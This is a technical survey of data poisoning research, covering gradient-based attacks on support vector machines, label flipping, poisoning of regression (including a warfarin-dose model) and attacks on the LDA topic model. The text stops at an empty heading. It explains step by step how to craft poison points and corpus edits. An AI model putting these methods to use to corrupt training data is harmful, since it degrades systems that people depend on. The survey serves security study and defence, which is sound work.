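# Data poisoning attacks on neural networks, topic models and autoregressive models: what the literature covers and what it leaves out

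## What is data poisoning, and how are attacks classified?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning system's training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. An attacker can add items to the data, change existing items, or alter their labels. This is possible because developers gather data from the web, users and other outside sources, usually without checking each item. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users and began making offensive statements. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) points out that a malicious user could gradually poison PDFRate, an online malware detector that lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts, by sending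 wrong feedback.

Poisoning is a training-time attack. A test-time attack, also called evasion, doesn't change the model but alters the inputs it receives after training, as when a spammer rewords a message until it gets through a fixed filter. The attacker has to repeat that work for each new message, whereas the effect of poisoning lasts until someone retrains the model on clean data. Some surveys cover both kinds of attack together. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups poisoning with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules, because both attack the model through data. However, poisoning requires a way to alter the training set, while a jailbreak requires only a prompt.

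In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to set off the learned behaviour. Because this second step requires access to inputs after deployment, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) separates backdoors from "training-only" attacks, which don't need that access. This report still counts backdoors as poisoning because the attacker corrupts the training data.

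### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker is after, what the attacker knows, what the attacker may alter, and how much of it.

As to goals, Cinà and colleagues distinguish three. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on inputs in general. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not touch, and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor attack changes the output only where the trigger appears. (Security papers often use other words: an attack that ruins the service for everyone is an "availability" violation, and one that slips something past a working system is an "integrity" violation.)

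The same poisoning method can serve different goals. Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned a simple classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 1,000 images, in two ways, changing only the attacker's objective. When they aimed to cause errors of any kind, poison making up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the overall error rate. When they aimed only to have 8s read as 3s, less than 4% raised the error rate on 8s from roughly 20% to 50%, and the error rate on 3s also rose slightly as a side effect.

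Attacks can be classified by what the attacker knows. Muñoz-González and colleagues divide this knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm (with the loss it minimises) and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, a grey-box attacker knows some, and a black-box attacker knows none. An attacker who lacks the training data can collect similar data, and one who doesn't know the algorithm can train a model with a different one. Either substitute is called a surrogate. Cinà and colleagues add knowledge of the test inputs, which earlier schemes had left out. This matters for targeted attacks, because poison built around one photograph of an object should not be expected to work on another photograph of the same object.

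The definitions of these labels vary between surveys. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) reserves "black-box" for an attacker who has neither the algorithm nor the data. Cinà and colleagues use "black-box transfer" for an attacker who has partial knowledge and works through a surrogate, though they acknowledge that this stretches the term. The same experiment can therefore be grey-box in one survey and black-box in another, so a count of "black-box attacks" means little without the definition used.

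What an attacker can alter depends on how data reach the learner. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats adding items as more realistic than changing existing ones, which normally requires breaking into the defender's database. Altering a whole data set fits a different setting, in which the owner perturbs the data before release so that nobody can usefully train on them. *EvaLDA* (2020), a paper on test-time attacks, describes poisoning as harder because it requires edit access to the entire training corpus. This is true of some poisoning attacks, but not of those that only add documents.

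Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In many settings the victim assigns them, so the attacker must craft items that will receive the desired label. In clean-label attacks, the labels also look correct to a human inspector. In other settings, such as PDFRate's feedback button, the attacker controls only the label.

The attacker's budget limits these changes, and it takes several forms. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) lets the attacker rewrite at most $K$ examples, arbitrarily within a bounded region. Image attacks often limit how far each pixel may move. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) sets no hard limit and instead penalizes each change, with a weight that balances the penalty against the damage. Budgets of different forms are hard to compare because there is no common scale for, say, rewriting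 3% of the items at will and changing every item slightly.

### The bilevel problem

Most of the mathematics of poisoning starts from one formulation. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poison, and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of poisons that the budget allows. The learner is the procedure that turns data into a model with parameters $\theta$, by minimising a training loss $L$. The attacker has a separate loss $A$, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then

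$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; A(\theta(P)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup P;\, \theta).$$

The attacker chooses the poison so that training on the clean data plus the poison produces a model as useful to the attacker as possible. This is a bilevel problem because the constraint is itself an optimisation problem. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a game between a leader and a follower, in which the attacker moves first and has to plan for the training procedure responding with its best fit. $A$ is minus the error on clean data for an indiscriminate attack, and the loss on the chosen inputs with the attacker's labels for a targeted one.

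A small example shows all the parts. Suppose the learner fits a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, by least squares. The best slope is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$. With the clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ this gives $(1+4)/(1+4) = 1$, a perfect fit. Now the attacker, who wants the slope as low as possible, adds the point $(2,-2)$:

$$\theta = \frac{1 + 4 - 4}{1 + 4 + 4} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

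Adding one point nearly flattens the line and raises the mean squared error on the two clean points from 0 to about 1.98.

How much damage the attacker can do depends almost entirely on what they may alter and by how much, even for a learner with a single parameter. A general poison point $(a,b)$ gives a slope of $(5+ab)/(5+a^2)$. If the attacker may choose any $b$, they can make the slope as low as they like; with $a=2$, for example, it is $(5+2b)/9$. If $b$ must stay at $-2$ and only $a$ is free, the lowest slope is about $-0.17$, at $a \approx 5.85$. If neither coordinate may exceed 2 in size, no single point lowers the slope more than $(2,-2)$, but two such points bring it to $-3/13$.

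### Why smooth data and full knowledge help

The example has a formula for the slope. Most learners have none, and trying out poisons one by one, with a full training run for each, soon becomes too expensive. The standard way round this uses gradients. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed that the bilevel problem becomes manageable when certain optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) describe the trained model. In the simplest case these amount to one equation: at the end of training the gradient of the loss is zero,

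$$\nabla_\theta L(D \cup P;\, \theta) = 0.$$

If the attacker nudges a poison item $x$, the parameters must shift so that the equation stays true. Differentiating it gives the size of the shift, and the chain rule then gives the effect on the attacker's loss:

$$\nabla_x A = -\,(\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L)\,(\nabla_\theta^2 L)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta A.$$

This gradient lets the attacker choose which way to move $x$ without trying every direction. The attacker moves $x$ slightly against the gradient, retrains, and repeats. In the least-squares example, at the point $(2,-2)$, the formula gives a fall in the slope of $22/81$, about 0.27, per unit of movement to the right.

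The gradient calculation has three requirements. The item $x$ must allow small changes, which is possible for pixel values but not for words. The equation must determine the trained model, which it does when the training problem is convex, meaning roughly that its loss has a single valley. The attacker also needs the data, the loss and the trained parameters, since all appear in the formula. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) states that correct gradients require white-box access. An attacker without it runs the same calculation on a surrogate and relies on the poison also working against the real model. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), on regression, formulates its black-box attack this way, with substitute data in place of the real training set.

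Even an attacker with full knowledge needs a lot of time and memory for this calculation. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that inverting the matrix $\nabla_\theta^2 L$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and memory proportional to the square. For a model with a million parameters, the matrix would have a trillion entries. There are shortcuts, but they still require training to get very close to the exact optimum.

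Discrete data break the method at an earlier point. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the learner stores the neighbourhood as a row of zeros with a single one. A gradient step may produce a house that is 0.4 in one neighbourhood and 0.6 in another. They say earlier attacks on regression accepted such values during the optimisation and rounded them at the end, which can leave the poison weaker than it need be. The alternative is to search the valid combinations directly, but their number grows exponentially with the number of features. One malware data set that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has 400 yes-or-no features, and therefore $2^{400}$ possible items. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, describe the discrete problem as generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every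 case efficiently. They use gradients only to shortlist the features worth changing.

Poisoning can be tractable even when the data are discrete. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, calls the bilevel problem "NP-hard in general", whether or not the data are continuous, but lists learners for which tractable solutions exist: linear regression, logistic regression, support vector machines and latent Dirichlet allocation. The attack on latent Dirichlet allocation, which learns from words, is tractable because of a relaxation in which the attacker treats word counts as real numbers while optimising.

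### The learners

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the training points on the margin or on the wrong side of it. Training an SVM is a convex problem, which made SVMs a natural first target for gradient-based poisoning.

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a topic model that represents each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. It infers both from word counts, without labels. An attacker might want to push a given word into or out of a topic.

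An autoregressive forecaster predicts the next value of a time series from its most recent values. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *State Attack on Autoregressive Models*, use the standard linear form, with $p$ past values and fixed coefficients $\hat\alpha_i$:

$$y_{t+1} = \hat{\alpha}_0 + \hat{\alpha}_1 x_t + \hat{\alpha}_2 x_{t-1} + \dots + \hat{\alpha}_p x_{t-p+1}.$$

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It shares its name with the autoregressive models used to forecast numerical series because both feed their own predictions back in to predict further ahead. They otherwise have little in common, since such a forecasting model has a handful of coefficients and takes numbers as input, while a language model may have billions of parameters and takes text.

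The literature also uses the word "poisoning" loosely for attacks on forecasting models. Zhang and colleagues list autoregressive models among the learners that poisoning research has covered. But Chen and Zhu attack a forecaster with fixed coefficients by disturbing its input series, and Wang and Chaudhuri note that an earlier attack on an autoregressive model does not alter the model's parameters. By the definition above, these are test-time attacks.

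A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The training problem is not convex, and in practice nobody solves it exactly, so the zero-gradient equation is much less useful to an attacker. As late as 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues wrote that existing gradient-based attacks worked only against learners with convex objectives.

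### How researchers describe the field

Papers on poisoning commonly describe earlier work as narrow. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it had "almost exclusively focused on the offline or batch settings", in which the attacker corrupts a fixed data set once, before training starts. In the online setting, data arrive one item at a time and the model keeps updating. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) gives much the same account of earlier work. Wang and Chaudhuri assume a white-box attacker who knows the whole data stream, its order and any defences. They concede that this is "a strong assumption" and cite four earlier papers that made it. On the type of data studied, Wu and colleagues write, "Studies in this field are abundant in the continuous domain".

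Together, these remarks describe the usual setting as batch training, an all-knowing attacker, and data that the attacker can change by arbitrarily small amounts. None of the four papers makes all three claims, and one could easily be true without the others. Researchers made the remarks on batch training and continuous data while arguing that their own papers filled a gap, which is a reason to check those remarks against the literature they describe. Wang and Chaudhuri mention the white-box assumption to justify their own choice of attacker by precedent. That assumption needs particular care, because researchers often adopt it to measure the worst case, without believing that real attackers know so much. Wu and colleagues qualify their own generalization about continuous data by saying that work on discrete data does exist, but that most of it concerns backdoors, many of them in text.

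## How is a support vector machine poisoned?

The standard attack on a support vector machine adds one mislabelled point to the training data and then moves it, a little at a time, to where it does the most harm. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) introduced it in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. They call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but assume it as a worst case.

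The attacker starts by copying a training point from one class and flipping its label. The attacker measures harm by adding up the SVM's hinge loss over a separate validation set. For a point $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, the hinge loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the SVM's score, whose sign decides the class. The loss is zero for points on the correct side and outside the margin, and grows linearly as $y f(x)$ falls below 1. The attacker uses hinge loss instead of the more natural error count because the error count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

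From there, the attacker uses the gradient method described earlier, moving the poison in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest and stopping when a step barely raises it. For an SVM, that direction depends on the weight that training assigns to each point.

### Margin, error and reserve points

Training gives each point $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a cap $C$, which the developer sets in advance. The score of a new point is

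$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b,$$

where $K$ measures the similarity of two points (in the simplest case it is their dot product) and $b$ is a constant. Let $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$, which is zero for a point exactly on its margin. At the optimum, the KKT conditions put every training point into one of three groups:

| Group | Position | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | $g_i > 0$, safely outside the margin | $\alpha_i = 0$ |
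| Margin support vectors | $g_i = 0$, exactly on the margin | $0 < \alpha_i < C$ |
| Error support vectors | $g_i < 0$, inside the margin or misclassified | $\alpha_i = C$ |

The weights must also balance between the two classes, so that $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j = 0$. In *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, Cauwenberghs and Poggio used these groups to compute the exact update to a trained SVM when a new point arrives, without retraining it from scratch. Biggio and colleagues used the same equations for the attack.

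### How the model responds when the poison moves

Suppose the poison $x_c$ moves slightly along one coordinate $u$. If no point changes group, the reserve points keep weight 0 and the error points keep weight $C$. Only the margin points' weights and $b$ can change, and they must change in such a way that each margin point stays on the margin. Writing $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$ and $S$ for the set of margin points, and differentiating $g_i = 0$ and the balance condition, gives

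$$\sum_{j \in S} Q_{ij} \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{ic}}{\partial u} + y_i \frac{\partial b}{\partial u} = 0 \;\; \text{for each } i \in S, \qquad \sum_{j \in S} y_j \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} = 0.$$

These are linear equations, with one unknown for each margin point and one for $b$, and there are just as many equations as unknowns. Solving them tells the attacker how the trained model will shift, without retraining it. The effect on a validation point $k$ is then

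$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial u} = \sum_{j \in S} Q_{kj} \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u} + y_k \frac{\partial b}{\partial u}.$$

The middle term is the direct effect of the poison, and the other two are the model's adjustment to it. The attacker sums $-\partial g_k/\partial u$ over the validation points with positive loss. Repeating this for every coordinate gives the direction in which the validation loss increases fastest.

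A small example in the plane shows why the adjustment matters. Let $C = 1$, with positive points at $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, a negative point at $(-1,0)$, and the poison, labelled negative, at $(\tfrac12, q)$. For $q$ between 0 and about 1.22, the points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ lie on the margin with weight $\tfrac34$ each, the other two are error points with weight 1, and the score is $f(x) = x_1 - q x_2$. Raising the poison tilts the boundary, and the SVM misclassifies a positive validation point at $(1,2)$ once $q$ passes $\tfrac12$. Moving the poison sideways doesn't change the model, although an attacker who treated the weights as fixed would expect it to. As the poison moves right, the weight of each margin point rises by $\tfrac12$ per unit, which exactly cancels the poison's direct effect on the model.

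When $q$ reaches about 1.22, the poison reaches the margin and changes group. Its weight no longer has to stay at $C$, so the formula for the score no longer holds. Cauwenberghs and Poggio list the other ways a point can change group: a margin point's weight can fall to 0 or rise to $C$, or a reserve or error point can reach the margin. The derivative is valid only up to the first such change, which is hard to predict. Biggio and colleagues therefore use a small fixed step and recompute the SVM after each one. They also warn against starting the poison too close to the class whose label it carries, because it may become a reserve point, with no weight and no gradient to follow.

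### Kernels

With the dot product as $K$, the SVM's boundary is a straight line or plane. Other choices, called kernels, give curved boundaries by implicitly mapping the data into a space with more dimensions. The attack needs little change to handle them, because the position of the poison enters the equations only through $K$. The attacker just needs the kernel's gradient with respect to $x_c$:

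- for the linear kernel $x_i \cdot x_c$, it is $x_i$;
- for the polynomial kernel $(x_i \cdot x_c + R)^d$, it is $d\,(x_i \cdot x_c + R)^{d-1} x_i$;
- for the radial basis function (RBF) kernel $e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x_i - x_c\rVert^2}$, it is $\gamma K(x_i, x_c)(x_i - x_c)$, which is tiny for distant points, so the poison mostly affects its own neighbourhood.

This attack produces an actual input, whereas earlier attacks on nonlinear learners constructed their points in the higher-dimensional space, where an attacker has no practical way to place data. For an image, the input is the pixel values. For a spam filter, someone would still have to write an email with the required features, and Biggio and colleagues leave that problem open.

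*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) shows that the same kernel gradients can also be used for test-time attacks. The calculation is much simpler there because the model is fixed, so the gradient of the score is just $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i \nabla K(x, x_i)$, with no adjustment terms.

### One poison point among a hundred

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using three pairs (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0). They trained a linear SVM on 100 images, used 500 more for validation, and tested on about 2,000 images per digit. One poison point raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts with a randomly chosen image whose label has been flipped. The error rises well above its starting level as the attack changes the image, so these changes add a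 lot to the damage. The final images look like blurred mixtures of the two digits. For example, the lower part of the 7 labelled as a 1 has straightened.

The result is striking, but the training set was so small that one point made up about 1% of the data. In the full MNIST training set, which has roughly 12,000 images for a pair of digits, 1% would be about 120 poison points. There were also far more pixels than training images, so a linear boundary could tilt in many directions and still fit the clean data. Both conditions probably favoured the attacker. Biggio and colleagues describe these as "exemplary runs". When they averaged over repeated runs with more poison points, the error rose steadily with the share of poison but varied a lot from run to run, which they attributed to the small samples.

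They optimised those extra points one at a time, and suggest that optimising them all together might work better. They also consider the attacker's control over labels an important practical limitation.

### A recipe for other learners

The method isn't specific to SVMs. The gradient formula given earlier, for a learner whose training loss has zero gradient, is the simplest case of a procedure by Mei and Zhu that also allows for constraints on training. The learner's optimality conditions then form a system of equations $F(D, \theta, \lambda, \mu) = 0$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the multipliers that come with the constraints. The implicit function theorem says that if $F$ is smooth and its matrix of derivatives with respect to $(\theta, \lambda, \mu)$ is invertible, then the trained model is locally a function of the data, with derivative

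$$\frac{\partial (\theta, \lambda, \mu)}{\partial D} = -\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial (\theta, \lambda, \mu)}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial D}.$$

The linear equations for the SVM come from its optimality conditions. Attacking a different learner in the same way requires that learner's optimality conditions and their derivatives. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class from a weighted sum of features, the attacker inverts the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The usual penalty on large weights makes this matrix invertible.

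Mei and Zhu's attacker also has a different aim and much more access. Biggio and colleagues' attacker adds points to cause as many errors as possible. Mei and Zhu's attacker aims for a particular model, may edit the features of every training item, and minimises the distance from the target model plus a penalty for the edits. In one experiment, on 1,600 wines with 11 measured features, the attacker wanted an SVM to treat alcohol as the only sign of quality. The attack reached the target with a penalty of 370, against 515 for a simple method that moved each wine separately. In another, on 4,601 emails, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The penalty was 232, compared with 390 for setting that feature to zero in every email. The attack beat simple baselines in both experiments, but both assume an attacker who can rewrite the whole data set, so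 they give little evidence of what someone with less access could do.

The regression example shows that the best attack depends on how the size of the changes is measured. Records for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000 show the number of frozen days falling by about 0.1 a year. The attacker wants ordinary least squares to find no downward trend and may change only the recorded number of days. If the attacker minimises the sum of squared changes, the best attack adjusts almost every year slightly. With a slope of exactly $-0.1$, each year's figure changes by 0.1 days for every year between it and 1950, so by at most 5 days. If the attacker minimises the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, by about 172 days for the same slope. Both attacks flatten the trend completely, but anyone looking at a plot would notice the second. As a defence, Mei and Zhu suggest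 that analysts check the items an optimal attacker would be most likely to change.

### Flipping labels

Mei and Zhu left changes to discrete labels for future work, but Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) had already attacked SVMs by changing labels in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. Their attacker can flip a limited number of labels but can't move any point, which makes the problem discrete. There are more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core machine and gave up after a month. Picking the flips one at a time using the current classifier also works poorly, because each flip can change the classifier.

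The attacker solves an easier problem instead, looking for labels that the original SVM fits badly but an SVM trained on them fits well, so that the new model is far from the old one. Each training point appears twice, once with each label, and the two copies share a total weight of 1. The attacker lets these weights take any value between 0 and 1, then alternates between training an SVM with the current weights and choosing new weights for the current SVM. Both steps are standard optimisation problems. After 5 to 10 rounds, the attacker flips the labels whose flipped copies have the largest weights. For 300 points, this takes about 3 seconds. Like other relaxations, it doesn't guarantee the best set of flips.

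On artificial data with 100 training points, 20 random flips barely affected a linear SVM, whose error went from 1.8% to 1.9%, while 20 chosen flips raised it to 21.8%. Xiao and colleagues then used ten real data sets, with the classes balanced so that guessing gives 50% error, and counted how many flips brought an SVM to that level. With 200 training points and an RBF kernel, their method needed to flip between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, fewer than any alternative on all ten sets. (The lowest figure comes from a data set on which the clean SVM was already wrong at least a third of the time.)

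For linear SVMs the advantage mostly disappears. Xiao and colleagues state that their method needed fewer flips with both kernels. But in their own table, at 200 training points, flipping the points furthest from the boundary, which requires no optimisation, needed fewer flips on four of the ten data sets and tied on a fifth.

In these experiments, when the training set grew from 100 to 300 points, the share of labels that the attacker had to flip rose on nine of the ten data sets with the RBF kernel, from 7.7% to 14.1% on one of them. With the linear kernel, it stayed roughly constant. Results from 100 points may therefore exaggerate the weakness of RBF SVMs in particular, although 300 points is still too few to show what happens at realistic sizes.

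An earlier paper, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), had studied the same threat using heuristic attacks and proposed a more robust SVM. Xiao and colleagues found that this SVM handled random label errors well, but that errors chosen by an attacker still badly degraded it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a later label-flipping method by Paudice and colleagues that multiplied classification error by 6.0, 4.5 and 2.8 on three data sets. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) identifies a family of NP-hard poisoning problems with diminishing returns, in which each further change adds less than it would have added earlier. For these problems, picking changes greedily does come with a guarantee.

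### Poisoning a regression

In regression the label is a number, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust it as well as the features. *Manipulating Machine Learning* applies the KKT method to four kinds of linear regression and optimises each poison point's features and label together. The attacker adds points, up to 20% of the training set, with all values scaled between 0 and 1.

The best attack produced a mean squared error 155.7 times that of the clean model, and up to 6.83 times that of a baseline adapted from an attack on classification. The paper attributes much of the improvement over the baseline to optimising the response values, but its results on house prices, where the factor of 6.83 comes from, make this less clear. Against LASSO, a regression method that pushes many coefficients to zero, the baseline gave an error of 0.054 at 20% poison. Optimising the response values as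 well didn't improve the attack, giving an error of 0.052. The error rose to 0.369, a typical miss of about 60% of the price range, only when the attacker also measured damage on a separate validation set instead of the training data. The paper has no run with the validation objective and fixed responses, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

The paper also tests a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. With 20% poison, the dose predicted by LASSO changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. (The paper's text calls these figures averages, but the table gives them as quantiles.) With 8% poison, the change was still about 75% for half of the patients.

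The gradients tended to move poison points away from the regression line and towards the corners of the allowed range. This suggested a much faster attack: draw random points with the same mean and covariance as the training data, round their features to the corners, and query the model to decide whether the response should be 0 or 1. The attacker doesn't need to know the training data or the exact algorithm. On the house data, the full optimisation took over five minutes, while this attack took about a tenth of a second. It was usually weaker, but on one combination of model and data set it beat the best optimised attack by 11%.

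Regression remained a side topic for some time. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) still described poisoning research as mostly about classification, and added another black-box attack with a medical example.

### How close are these attacks to the worst case?

Gradient attacks stop at a local maximum of the error near their starting point. A higher maximum may exist elsewhere, because the attacker's optimization problem is usually not convex, even when the learner's is. On two-dimensional data, Biggio and colleagues could plot the whole error surface and see that the attack had reached a good maximum, but this is impossible for images with 784 pixels.

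Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tried to measure the gap. They first ran a local search from five random starting points on eight data sets, adding poison equal to 5–20% of the clean training data. The damage varied widely. On the Spambase emails, 5% poison cut accuracy by 26 percentage points. On breast cancer data with nine features, adding ten poison points to about 205 clean ones cut it by only 1.4 points, much less than the single point did in the MNIST experiment. The two experiments used different learners, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the MNIST figure shouldn't be taken as typical. Costa and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the variation, such as how confident the clean model is and whether the attacker can use feature combinations that never occur in real data,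 but they didn't test them.

They then rewrote the bilevel problem exactly, as a single problem whose only non-convex parts are products of two bounded variables. A solver can use this version to compute an upper limit on the training loss that any attack within the budget could cause. An attack that reaches this limit is optimal. With an hour per problem, the new formulation gave much tighter limits than the standard one, but proving that an attack was optimal remained difficult. Even for logistic regression, then, the losses reported from local search are only lower bounds on the damage an attacker can do.

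## How is a topic model poisoned?

The natural target for an attack on latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is the list of most probable words that people read when they inspect a topic. LDA learns from documents without labels, so an attacker has no labels to flip and no error rate to raise. In *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Mei and Zhu (2015) note that attackers have an incentive to manipulate LDA's output if it affects decisions, especially when money is involved. They ask how an attacker could change a corpus as little as possible and still make LDA produce chosen topics. Their attack appears to be the only published one that poisons LDA.

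### How LDA finds its topics

LDA assumes that each word in a document comes from drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic. Training starts from the words and looks for topics and mixtures that could have produced them. The exact calculation is intractable, so developers use one of two approximations. The first, Gibbs sampling, is a random simulation that repeatedly reassigns each word to a topic. The second, variational inference, turns training into an optimisation problem, and Mei and Zhu attack this version, whose equations an attacker can differentiate.

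Suppose word $v$ occurs $m_{dv}$ times in document $d$. Variational inference gives each topic $k$ a share $\lambda_{dvk}$ of those occurrences, with the shares adding up to 1. It then keeps two tallies:

$$\eta_{kv} = \beta + \sum_d m_{dv}\lambda_{dvk}, \qquad \gamma_{dk} = \alpha + \sum_v m_{dv}\lambda_{dvk}.$$

The first is roughly the number of times word $v$ occurs in topic $k$ across the whole corpus, and the second is roughly the number of words in document $d$ that belong to topic $k$. The developer chooses the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are usually small. The shares in turn depend on the tallies:

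$$\lambda_{dvk} \propto \exp\Big(\Psi(\gamma_{dk}) + \Psi(\eta_{kv}) - \Psi\big(\textstyle\sum_u \eta_{ku}\big)\Big).$$

$\Psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values, so a topic's share of a word is roughly proportional to how much of the document belongs to the topic, multiplied by how common the word is in the topic. Training updates the shares and the tallies in turn until they stop changing. The estimated probability of word $v$ in topic $k$ is $\hat\varphi_{kv} = \eta_{kv}/N_k$, where $N_k = \sum_u \eta_{ku}$. The list that the user sees is sorted by this probability.

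### From target topics to word counts

The attacker starts by writing down target topics $\varphi^*$. These could be the clean topics with one word's probability raised or lowered. In its simplest form, the attacker's loss is the squared distance between the trained topics and the targets:

$$A = \tfrac12 \sum_{k,v} (\hat\varphi_{kv} - \varphi^*_{kv})^2.$$

One budget limits the total number of word changes in the corpus. Another limits the changes in each document, so the attacker can't rewrite a few documents completely.

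Once the word counts are relaxed to real numbers, the next step is implicit differentiation, as in the attack on support vector machines, with the three sets of equations above replacing the SVM's optimality conditions. But there are far more unknowns. For a hypothetical corpus of 2,740 documents with 100 distinct words each, a vocabulary of 5,000 words and 10 topics, the shares alone account for 2.74 million. The tallies bring the total to about 2.8 million, so the matrix that the attacker would have to invert has nearly 8 trillion entries.

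Mei and Zhu avoid the inverse with a shortcut. If the attacker adds a small amount of word $v$ to document $d$, the tally for topic $k$ rises by about that amount times the topic's current share:

$$\frac{\partial \eta_{kv}}{\partial m_{dv}} \approx \lambda_{dvk}.$$

The effect on the probability of any word $u$ in the topic follows from the definition of $\hat\varphi$:

$$\frac{\partial \hat\varphi_{ku}}{\partial m_{dv}} \approx \frac{\lambda_{dvk}}{N_k}\big(\mathbf{1}[u=v] - \hat\varphi_{ku}\big),$$

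where $\mathbf{1}[u=v]$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are the same word and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the attacker's loss.

By the formula, an attacker needs fewer added copies of a word if they go into documents that are already about the target topic. Suppose the topic's tallies sum to 10,000, the word has a tally of 20, and it needs a probability of 0.008 to reach the top ten. Its tally must rise by about 60.5. That takes about 67 added copies in documents where the topic's share of the word is 0.9, and about 202 where the share is 0.3.

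The shortcut ignores how adding a word to one document changes the word's topic shares in all the others, which can matter. Suppose there are two topics, and the first has a 0.9 share of the word in half of its occurrences and a 0.1 share in the other half. Adding one copy to a document where the share is 0.9 gives the first topic 0.9 directly. It also makes the word more typical of that topic, which raises the topic's share of every other occurrence. If the documents' topic mixtures stay fixed, this feedback adds roughly another 0.225, for a total of 1.125. In a document where the share is 0.1, the shortcut predicts a gain of 0.1, but the feedback turns it into a loss of about 0.125. This probably does little harm when the attacker is promoting a word, because the gradient is largest for documents where its sign is right.

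Unlike training a linear SVM, variational inference isn't a convex problem, so the equations can have several solutions, and a different random start may lead to different topics. The derivative applies only to the solution that training has reached. Mei and Zhu therefore describe their solution as efficient "up to local optima".

### Rounding

The attacker takes a gradient step, brings the result back within the budgets, and repeats. At the end, the counts have to become whole numbers again, and ordinary rounding could erase the attack. For example, if the optimisation adds 0.2 to a word's count in each of five documents, rounding removes all five additions. Mei and Zhu's projection instead preserves the word's total across the corpus, so it adds one whole occurrence of the word to one document.

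Adding one whole word to a single document can replace adding a fifth of a word to each of five documents, because the tally $\eta_{kv}$ is a sum over documents. If the topic's shares of the word in the five documents are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the fractional version adds $0.2 \times 3.9 = 0.78$ to the tally. One whole word adds between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the document, so rounding loses little and can even increase the effect. The total change to the corpus is the same, but one document now changes by a whole word instead of a fifth, which uses more of that document's budget.

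Discrete data are less of an obstacle for LDA than in the house-price example, where each record has to be valid by itself. LDA depends on word counts summed over many documents, and word order doesn't affect it.

### Promoting "marijuana" and demoting "Iraq"

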